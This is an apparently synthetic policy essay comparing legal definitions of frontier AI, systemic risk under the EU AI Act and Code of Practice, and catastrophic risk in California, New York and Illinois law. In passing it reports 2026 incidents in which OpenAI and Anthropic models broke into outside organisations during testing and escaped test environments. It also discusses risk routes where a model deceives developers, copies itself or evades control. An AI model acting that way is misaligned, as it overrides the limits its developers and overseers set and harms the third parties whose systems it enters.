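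Version 2.0 of TC260's framework said that nobody could rule out an unexpected leap in machine intelligence "in the future". *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will escape human prediction and control.

The new version still covers much more than frontier risk. A Korean opinion column, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, contrasts the Chinese list of risks with the debate in the US Congress, which focuses on how powerful models are. That list also includes threats to ideological security and cultural diversity, and supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls. But Chinese officials do discuss frontier models specifically. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that Wang Lihong, a senior official at the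 internet regulator, warned on 1 September 2026 about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

| Document | How it selects models | Misuse | Loss of control | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Absolute: foundation models that could be severely dangerous | Named | Named | Through deceptive behaviour and alignment techniques |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Relative: match or exceed the most advanced | Named | Named | Named, as a cause of control problems |
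| Seoul Commitments, 2024 | Relative, with thresholds that companies set | Named | Not named | Not named |
| China's Framework 2.0, 2025 | No frontier class: grades risk by intelligence, setting and scale | Named | Named | Through "value alignment" |

### GPT-4 under each definition

GPT-4 shows how much the choice of definition matters. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 125.8, the highest score when the model came out in March 2023. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, scored 167 in September 2026.

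Under a rolling relative definition, a regulator might count a model as frontier if it scores within ten points of the current leader, a margin invented for this example. A second regulator might fix the line permanently at GPT-4's score. The table applies both rules to scores from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

| Date | Leading model | Its score | Rolling line | Fixed line | Is GPT-4 frontier under the rolling rule? |
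|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 115.8 | 125.8 | Yes |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 132.3 | 125.8 | No |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 140 | 125.8 | No |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 157 | 125.8 | No |

GPT-4 was out of the category by December 2024 at the latest, although its score had not changed. GPT-5 was out by September 2026, about 13 months after it led the field. Epoch estimates that the top score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a leading model would be more than ten points behind the top score, and so out of the category, in less than nine months. Under a strict "match or exceed" rule, it would be out as soon as a better model appeared.

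There are good reasons to stop classing old models as frontier models. Somebody planning an attack would probably choose a better model, and three years of use have given researchers time to learn what GPT-4 can do. Anderljung and colleagues would also allow a model to leave the category once society had stronger defences. But a rolling rule removes GPT-4 because another company has released something better, whether or not anybody has built those defences.

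The rolling rule has a more serious problem if a dangerous ability appears at a fixed level. Suppose models can give real help with a biological weapon once they reach 150 on the index. (This number is hypothetical, because the index measures general ability and can't be used to locate such a level.) In August 2025, the rule would cover the one model known to have reached 150. By September 2026, it would exempt every model between 150 and 157, even though those models would have the same dangerous ability and more developers could build them.

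Open-weight models make this worse because their developers cannot recall them. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models by about three months on average. At 14 points of progress a year, that is 3.5 points. A ten-point margin would include the best open-weight models, but a strict "match or exceed" rule would exclude them unless one took the lead.

The fixed line has the opposite fault. Every later leader in the table passes it, and by 2026 so would many cheaper models that nobody considers advanced. Almost every new general-purpose model would eventually count as "frontier", including those with abilities that people had already used safely for years. The EU's AI Act measures "high-impact capabilities" against the most advanced models, which raises the same question of whether to compare with models from a fixed date or with the latest ones.

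*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses "frontier AI" more loosely, without comparing models, to describe general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. By this definition, GPT-4 will always be a frontier model. A small chatbot that was never among the most advanced also qualifies, so "frontier" adds nothing to "general-purpose".

An absolute definition holds up best over time. It excludes GPT-4 if GPT-4 lacks the specified dangerous capability, and it still covers a model that has the capability after better models appear. This stability depends on reliable tests, and no regulator can test a model that does not yet exist. A relative rule is more useful for deciding which new models to examine first, because the most advanced models are the most likely to have new abilities. Using a relative rule to decide when duties end is dangerous, because a model can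 still be capable of harm after better ones overtake it.

### A narrow model that designs viruses

The comparisons so far have all involved general-purpose models, but a narrow model may also be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues cite researchers who used a narrow drug-discovery system to search for highly toxic molecules. It identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. This result is worrying even if nobody makes the molecules, although finding a candidate is only part of making a weapon.

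A model trained only on genetic sequences could propose changes that would make a virus spread more easily, even if it could not answer a question in English. A general benchmark index would give it no meaningful score, and the Seoul definition would exclude it because it is not general-purpose.

Anderljung and colleagues also deliberately exclude narrow models. They want special rules for foundation models because a developer may not foresee what those models can do. The harm from a narrow model built to increase the virulence of pathogens is at least foreseeable, so they think more targeted laws may suit such models better. They would still include a foundation model that someone could adapt to pose severe risks in one narrow field.

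A law written for weapons makers fits a laboratory that sets out to make a pathogen worse. It might not cover a vaccine company that trains a model to predict how a virus will change and finds that the same model can design a more dangerous one, because the company intended no harm.

The Bletchley Declaration is the only one of the three texts that includes narrow models in its definition of the frontier. It covers "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", provided that it also matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The declaration does not specify whether to compare general ability or the specific dangerous ability. A model built to design viruses would have less general ability than any leading chatbot, but it might be better than all of them at designing viruses. Comparing the dangerous ability makes more sense, but if a leading general-purpose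 model later became slightly better at designing viruses, the narrow model would no longer count as frontier AI, even though it would be as dangerous as before.

China's framework has no such condition, so officials could give the virus model a high risk grade because of its use. But the weapons passage that Jiang quotes concerns models trained on broad datasets, so a specialist design tool may need a separate rule.

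An absolute test of dangerous ability handles the virus model more simply if the drafters drop the requirement that the model be general. The test should also apply to combinations of models. A non-expert may be unable to use the virus model alone but could ask a general-purpose model to operate it, interpret the output and plan the laboratory work. A regulator who tested the two models separately might find neither alarming.

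### Objections to the word

Some critics want to abandon the term rather than define it better. *The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) calls for rejecting "so-called 'frontier AI'" because the term itself does harm. Schneier on Security argues that the idea of a frontier made land grabs, imperialism and exploitation seem permissible in the United States, and that it could do the same for AI. The metaphor also suggests that AI developers are claiming something nobody owns, which writers whose books were used as training data may dispute.

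*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that metaphors and definitions can influence political agendas and how well laws work. A legislator who thinks of AI companies as explorers may worry first about slowing them down.

The best defence of the term "frontier AI" is that policymakers need a name for the most capable current models, and the established alternatives, "general-purpose AI" and "foundation model", also cover many ordinary products. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* supports using "frontier AI" for this purpose but warns that governance should not cover only those models. The frontier metaphor has not always favoured AI companies either. Anderljung and colleagues used the term in a proposal for mandatory safety standards and possibly licences.

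This reply justifies the category better than it justifies the word "frontier." "The most capable current models" would be slightly longer but would identify the same group without suggesting conquest. It would also make the problem of time easier to see, because a drafter who writes "current" has to decide whether it means current when the law passes or when someone releases a model.

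## The three meanings of systemic risk

"Systemic risk" has three common meanings in AI policy. In finance, where the term comes from, it is the risk that one failure will cascade through a connected system. In ASEAN's guide, it covers broad effects of widespread AI use on society, such as job losses and environmental damage. In the EU's AI Act, it is a legal category for risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A harm that spreads through much of Europe's economy is therefore not a systemic risk under the Act if a less advanced model could equally have caused it.

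### Cascading failures and societal effects

Suppose a small bank cannot repay a larger one, which then cannot repay a third. Customers of a healthy fourth bank hear the news and withdraw their savings, so it fails too. The danger came from the connections between the banks, so none of them had to be large or unusual.

Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the use of "systemic risk" in policy back to a 1990 report on payments between banks. The term became much more prominent after the 2008 financial crisis. The EU then set up the European Systemic Risk Board, whose founding regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy. Under that regulation, any type of financial institution or market can be systemically important to some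 degree.

AI can produce the same kind of cascade. If many banks used fraud detection built on the same model, a faulty update could make all of them block legitimate payments at the same time. Shops would then be unable to pay their suppliers, and some suppliers would be unable to pay their staff. This could happen even with a model that is several years old and far from the frontier.

The societal meaning includes harms that occur even when nothing fails. Translators, for example, may lose their jobs because translation software works well. There may also be no single event to investigate, since thousands of companies each make a small decision to buy the software.

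*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) draws a related distinction between financial systemic risk, which arises inside a network of institutions, and many risks of general-purpose AI, which arise from how models interact with society. This makes the AI risks harder to measure. For example, a regulator can find out which banks owe each other money, but nobody keeps similar records of how much voters trust an election.

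### The Digital Services Act's list

EU legislators had already used "systemic risk" in the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services. Its duties on systemic risk apply to very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. As Carey notes, the DSA does not define the term. It lists risks instead, which Hacker and colleagues group into four categories:

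- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- risks to civic discourse and elections
- harm to minors and to people's well-being

A platform must look for these risks and reduce them, whatever technology it uses. If a primitive, decade-old ranking algorithm recommends self-harm videos to teenagers, the platform must still address that risk.

In the AI Act, legislators instead wrote a definition and left the list to the Code of Practice. A list is easier to apply because a company knows what its assessment must cover, but it can miss dangers that legislators did not foresee. A definition can cover those dangers, but somebody has to decide in each case whether a risk meets it. Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act, which they criticise for tying the concept to frontier capabilities.

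### Article 3(65), clause by clause

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), begins with a risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This part of the definition compares a model's abilities with those of other models and does not measure its impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

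The European Commission compares models with the most advanced ones "at any given point in time", so the standard shifts as the most advanced models improve. It also expects the set of covered models to change as society adapts to more advanced AI.

"Specific to" is the hardest phrase to interpret. The more workable reading is that advanced models must add a danger that weaker ones do not, and that the systemic risk is this added danger. For example, an advanced model might let a person with no training carry out an attack that used to require a team of experts. If the phrase instead meant that only advanced models could cause the risk, almost nothing would qualify, since people made chemical weapons and attacked computer networks long before AI.

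The risk must also have a "significant impact on the Union market". This impact can come from the models' reach, for instance if half of Europe's companies depend on one model. It can also come from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Harm that has not yet happened can count, but it must be more than remote speculation.

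Read literally, the definition covers even a grave violation of fundamental rights only if it significantly affects the market. Hacker and colleagues object to confining systemic risk to economic settings. The clause also limits the definition geographically. If a model helped somebody attack a power grid in Indonesia and the damage stayed there, the attack might not significantly affect the EU market, even if the same model were on sale in Europe. A country that copied the definition would at least have to replace "Union market" with a reference to its own market.

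Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it to the users. A model that writes insecure code fits this clause easily, because the same weakness can enter thousands of programs. A biological attack fits less well, because the disease would spread from person to person rather than along the value chain. The clause makes sense here only if it refers to the spread of the dangerous ability, which would be available in every product built on the model.

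According to the European Commission, a model with systemic risk generally keeps that classification even if excellent safeguards make harm less likely. Safeguards can make the systemic risk acceptable, but the model still presents it. A provider can contest the classification only by showing that the model would pose no systemic risk even without safeguards. In the classification of models, "systemic risk" therefore works more like "hazard", because it describes what the model could do rather than how likely anyone is to suffer harm.

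Recital 110 helps to interpret the definition. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law but do not create duties. This one covers major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and harmful discrimination and disinformation. It also mentions an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city or community, which is close to the financial meaning. Another recital, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The recitals therefore cover many kinds of harm, but only from highly capable models.

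### How the Code of Practice applies the definition

Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In practice, they therefore use the definition in Appendix 1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* starts from five types of risk, which match the five interests in Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

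They illustrate these types with a long list of examples, including threats to critical infrastructure, privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes. The list also includes concentration of power, sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent. The provider has to consider each example and decide whether it meets the definition of systemic risk.

To qualify, a risk needs three essential characteristics, all taken from Article 3(65). It must be specific to high-impact capabilities, it must have a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain. Six further characteristics count in favour of treating a risk as systemic:

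- It grows with a model's capabilities or appears only at the frontier.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than people can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

Samwald and colleagues do not weight these six contributing characteristics or say how many a risk should have. But separating them from the other characteristics helps clarify what "specific to" means. A risk that merely grows with capability has a contributing characteristic, so being "specific" to high-impact capabilities presumably requires more than that.

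The appendix also lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk. Fourteen are capabilities, such as finding ways to attack computers or evading human oversight. Ten are propensities, meaning things a model tends to do, such as discriminating or resisting changes to its goals. The other 13 concern the model's configuration and surroundings, including its access to tools and its number of users. Providers have to consider how these sources combine. A model that can break into computers is more worrying if it also tends to ignore instructions and has unrestricted internet access.

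From all this, Samwald and colleagues derive four specified systemic risks:

- **CBRN:** enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people losing control of a model, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
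- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling somebody to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers.

Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess these four risks. A signatory cannot, for example, skip cyber offence by arguing that attacks are not specific to its model's capabilities.

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had cut the required list to the present four risks and moved discrimination to the other risks for possible consideration. The final text still includes both subjects, but discrimination appears only as an example of a risk to fundamental rights, and the ability to automate AI research only as a source of risk.

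### What providers must do about other risks

Measure 2.1 of the Code requires a provider to list other risks, beyond the four specified ones, that could come from its model and might be systemic. To compile this list, the provider must consider the five types of risk, information about similar models, serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The provider then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.

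Any risk the provider identifies this way gets the same treatment as the four. The provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider has to add safeguards and assess the risk again. A provider that identified large-scale discrimination as systemic would have to study it as seriously as biological weapons.

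The weak point is that the provider identifies the risks. It has a reason to keep the list short, since each added risk means more work and possibly a later release. Carey argues that the Act therefore leaves private companies to decide much of what systemic risk means. The Code (Samwald et al.) limits their freedom somewhat. It requires signatories to interpret the appendix in good faith, and the AI Office can send a provider information that makes a risk hard to ignore. But if a company considers discrimination and concludes that it is not specific to its model's advanced capabilities, the text of the Act offers reasonable support for that conclusion.

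### Four cases

The table applies the three essential characteristics to four harms. The answers are rough judgements, and a court might disagree with some of them.

| Case | Specific to high-impact capabilities? | Significant impact on the Union market? | Able to spread across the value chain? | Systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon made with a leading model's help | Yes, if weaker models help much less | Yes | Yes, on a generous reading | Yes, and specified in the Code |
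| Job losses | Only in work that weaker models cannot do | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Energy use | Probably not | Possibly | Yes | Probably not |
| Intimate deepfakes made with a weak model | No | Arguably, given enough victims | Yes | No |

Help with building a biological weapon is the easiest risk to classify as systemic today. But if the standard moves as the most advanced models improve, this risk would stop being specific to those models once less advanced ones could give the same help. Although the Act's definition alone does not prevent this, the Code does so for its signatories by naming chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks in advance.

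Job losses meet the market clause more plainly than any other case, since employment is part of the market. But it is hard to decide which losses come from high-impact capabilities. A company may need only a modest model to replace its telephone staff, but one of the best to replace experienced programmers. A provider would have to distinguish these two kinds of losses, and also separate its own model's effect from that of its competitors' models. It could reasonably argue that no pre-release test can do this.

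Energy use depends mainly on a model's size and how often people use it. An inefficient model with mediocre abilities can use as much electricity as an excellent one. If electricity use counted as "specific to" a model's high capabilities because those capabilities lead people to use it more, so would almost every other consequence of a popular model, and the phrase would exclude very little.

The deepfakes do not meet the first clause. If the model is not among the most advanced, its provider has no systemic-risk duties unless the European Commission designates the model separately. This holds even though Samwald and colleagues name non-consensual intimate images among their examples. A provider of a leading model might still have to consider such images if its model created a danger that older ones did not, such as the ability to make convincing videos of thousands of people at almost no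 cost.

Other parts of the Act give victims some protection. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that deepfakes have needed labels since August 2026 and that the ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content applies from 2 December. These rules are probably a better remedy than a risk assessment by the developer of a different and much more advanced model.

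### A serious harm that "specific to" excludes

The exclusion is harder to defend when no other rule covers the harm. A cheap model, two years behind the leading ones, could be built into the software that most European recruitment agencies use. If the agencies process ten million applications a year and the model wrongly rejects an extra 2% because of the applicants' names, that is 200,000 applications a year. The model would have wide reach, and the harm would affect a fundamental right and spread through every product built on the model.

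Bias in an advanced model still isn't a systemic risk in the EU sense, because weaker models have it too. If the latest models discriminate less, the harm comes from the weaker models' lack of ability. Hacker and colleagues warn that discrimination at scale and systematic false answers may both fall outside the AI Act's definition for this reason, although they can destabilise institutions.

The Act's rules on high-risk systems cover recruitment software, but the relevant ones do not apply until December 2027, and they deal with the finished system rather than the underlying model. The model's developer is in the best position to correct the bias for everybody, but would have no systemic-risk duty to do so. Carey describes a similar gap. Legislators recognised systemic risk in models, but a system in which the harm occurs may escape close oversight if it does not fit a predefined high-risk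 category.

The European Commission could try to close the gap by designating the recruitment model. Article 51, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page, lets it designate a model whose "impact" is equivalent to that of the most advanced ones. The Commission also accepts that less advanced models may pose systemic risks through their reach, or through scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and complete longer tasks. But designation would just bring the model under the rules. Its developer would still have to assess only the risks "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and could argue that an old and common bias is not one of them.

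### A narrow list or a broad one

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chapter's drafters explain why they kept its required list short. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. The core of the Act's definition, in their view, is that a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, so they urge the European Commission to state that the duties apply only to such risks.

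A narrow list allows a thorough assessment of each risk. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most model evaluations and ask for evaluators with a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience. At that rate, evaluating twenty required risks would take at least 400 working days, although several teams could work at the same time. Companies might write twenty superficial reports instead. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons is of little use unless biologists do it properly.

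Developers also have more influence over some risks than others. They can test whether a model finds weaknesses in software before releasing it, but its effect on employment in a particular country is hard to test because that also depends on wages, labour law and what other companies sell.

Those who want a broader concept think the narrow one is based on a misunderstanding of how systems fail. Hacker and colleagues point out that research on financial risk has concentrated on interactions, while the AI Act concentrates on the abilities of individual models. They propose four levels at which a systemic failure can arise. One widely used model may fail, or several models may fail at the same time. A model built into a large online platform may create a harmful feedback loop. Governments, police forces and financial institutions may come to depend on models and pass the models' errors on to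 everyone they serve.

Hacker and colleagues would judge whether such a failure is systemic by the scale of the damage, whether it is reversible, and how far it can spread through connected systems. They would also look for collective harm, which exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals. For example, one false answer about a polling station may stop one person voting, but if millions of people receive false answers, losing candidates may have good reason to dispute the result, which would leave even citizens who voted without difficulty worse off.

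This is a better account of systemic failure than the one in Article 3(65), but a weaker basis for duties on model developers, because many of the harms arise from choices that developers neither make nor see. The DSA can have a broad list partly because a platform controls which posts its users see, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model often does not know which products contain it. It is more sensible to require developers to test a short list of risks in depth, and to place separate duties on the organisations that deploy AI in employment, elections or finance. The EU has partly done this, but calling the short list "systemic risks" makes it look like a complete account of large-scale harm.

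### The definition in use since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Its press release announcing this gave five examples of systemic risk: the four specified in the Code and "threats to fundamental rights". The fifth is a broad type of risk listed in Appendix 1, which signatories do not have to identify in every case. The press release cannot add to the Code, but it suggests that officials do not want providers to treat the four specified risks as the only ones that matter.

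The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq. The earlier date is more credible because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, about AI enforcement. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates the post to the weekend of 29 and 30 August and reports that the European Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September.

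According to Mondaq, one set of questions covered safety and security, including independent evaluations and monitoring models after release. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Mätzler says providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their duties to assess and reduce such risks.

In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into a platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the European Commission had demanded information from both companies.

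On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen told journalists that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but officials had learned of some from the press. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises other questions about how the companies had changed their risk assessments and whether new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

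These incidents fit the Code's list better than they fit the Act's definition. They involved cyberattacks and models acting outside their developers' intentions, so cyber offence and loss of control are both relevant. Article 3(65) of the Act requires an impact on the Union market, so it matters whether the incidents affected Europe. The value-chain clause is harder to apply because the models reached other companies' computers directly from their developers' tests, not through a product built on them.

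It is also unclear whether the Act covers such tests at all. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A company could therefore argue that an unreleased model with dangerous abilities was not yet legally a general-purpose model.

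That argument is weaker if the company already sells a related model. The European Commission treats as one model all versions a provider derives from the same large training run, so an unreleased version may share the legal status of one already on the market. Samwald and colleagues also ask signatories to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. They said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

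## Catastrophic risk and its damage thresholds in American state law

In California, New York and Illinois, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. Meeting one of these thresholds is rarely enough, because the definition also specifies what the model must do and how much human supervision it can have while doing it. The EU's definition of systemic risk has no such figures.

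### California's definition

SB 53 as enacted, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's activities will "materially contribute" to harm above one of the two thresholds. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three listed things.

The law does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could anticipate it, and material if it is large enough to affect a decision. Neither word specifies a minimum probability. A developer that estimates a one in 10,000 chance of a mass poisoning each year must decide for itself whether that risk is material, and a competitor with the same estimate may decide differently.

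The activities covered are the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Storage matters because thieves could steal the weights of an unreleased model. Use includes work by the company's own staff with a model that nobody else can access.

A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without causing it. An attacker who releases a nerve agent causes the deaths, but a model has materially contributed to them if the attacker could not have made the agent without its help. If the attacker only used the model to translate a train timetable, it probably has not materially contributed.

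On the most natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together toward the "more than 50" threshold, so 11 deaths and 40 serious injuries would be enough. The financial threshold covers property "tangible or intangible", which probably includes money in a bank account. But a separate section excludes any loss in the value of equity. If a cyberattack destroys $300 million of equipment and the victim's shares fall by $5 billion, only the $300 million counts.

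The phrase "arising from a single incident" could grammatically apply to the property damage alone. However, the list of what the model must do depends on the same phrase, so deaths would then need no listed route at all, and legislators can hardly have meant that. The three routes are:

- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
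- engaging in conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The first route covers a model that helps a human attacker make a weapon, but the second does not cover a model that helps a human attacker break into computers. If a gang uses a model to write malware but itself directs the attack on a hospital network, the second route does not apply, even if 200 patients die. If the gang gives the model a list of hospitals and leaves it to attack them unsupervised for a week, the same deaths could count. This distinction is strange, since the developer could use many of the same safeguards against both attacks.

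The law then excludes three kinds of risk, including risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". This exclusion covers information in a chemistry textbook, but not information available only from a rival developer's chatbot. Because it applies only to information, it probably wouldn't cover a model's ability to explain what went wrong in a failed experiment from a photograph, which no textbook can do.

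The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use of a model. Finally, it excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it, which mostly repeats a condition in the main definition.

SB 53 protects employees who report dangers using almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, but with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". An employee who assesses safety risks at a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company does not have to publish an assessment of that model.

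### SB 1047 and the drafts of SB 53

California's legislators had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut their models down, and undergo third-party audits. The bill would also have prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing.

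SB 1047 used the term "critical harm". Its financial threshold, $500 million, was lower than SB 53's, and it referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number. It expressly covered a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and a general clause covered other harms of comparable severity. Because the bill could stop a release, a dispute over the meaning of "mass casualties" could have kept a company from releasing a product. SB 53 uses its definition mainly to determine what large developers must assess and disclose, so misjudging a borderline case has less serious consequences.

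Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 was an attempt to put their June 2025 report into law.

The definition changed a great deal in the bill's last two months. The table compares the July draft with the September text that became law.

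| Element | Draft of 8 July 2025 | Text of 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | Over $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | Over $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, without equity losses |
| Event | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |
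| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |

Lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 makes the law broader, while the other changes mostly make it narrower. A chemical attack that seriously injured 70 people would meet the September test but not the July one. A cyberattack that killed 150 people, carried out by human hackers with a model's help, would meet only the July test. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that legislators had narrowed the bill to address opposition concerns. Its long list of changes includes the new exclusions but not the lower threshold.

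Legislators also narrowed the duty to report critical safety incidents. This duty has four triggers, only one of which requires harm from a catastrophic risk. In the July draft, loss of control was a trigger if it caused financial loss or property damage, but the enacted law requires it to cause death or bodily injury.

Even if a court regarded the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models as loss of control, the enacted trigger would apply only if the break-in had physically hurt someone. A developer might still have to report such an event under another trigger, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if there is evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk.

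### New York and Illinois

New York initially passed a broader definition than California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm did not have to come from a single incident. For harm caused by a model acting without supervision, the act covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, while California's law lists four crimes. It also prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

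That first text directly addressed harm inflicted by a human attacker. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. This test helps a court more than California's "materially contribute" standard because it has the court consider what the developer could have done.

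Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The act had two damage figures, so she almost certainly did not mean that it lacked them. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace all of its text with California's law. She and the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise.

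The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the first text and adopted California's definition. The version now in the state's code, the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), matches SB 53 almost word for word. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, does too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to adopt the same core template.

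| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property damage or loss | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Event | Single incident | Single incident | Single incident |
| Routes | Weapons assistance; unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime; evading control | Same | Same |
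| Exclusions within the definition | Public information; lawful federal activity; no material contribution | Same | Same |
| Loss of equity | Excluded | Separate section headed "Loss of equity" | Excluded in the engrossed bill |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
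| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

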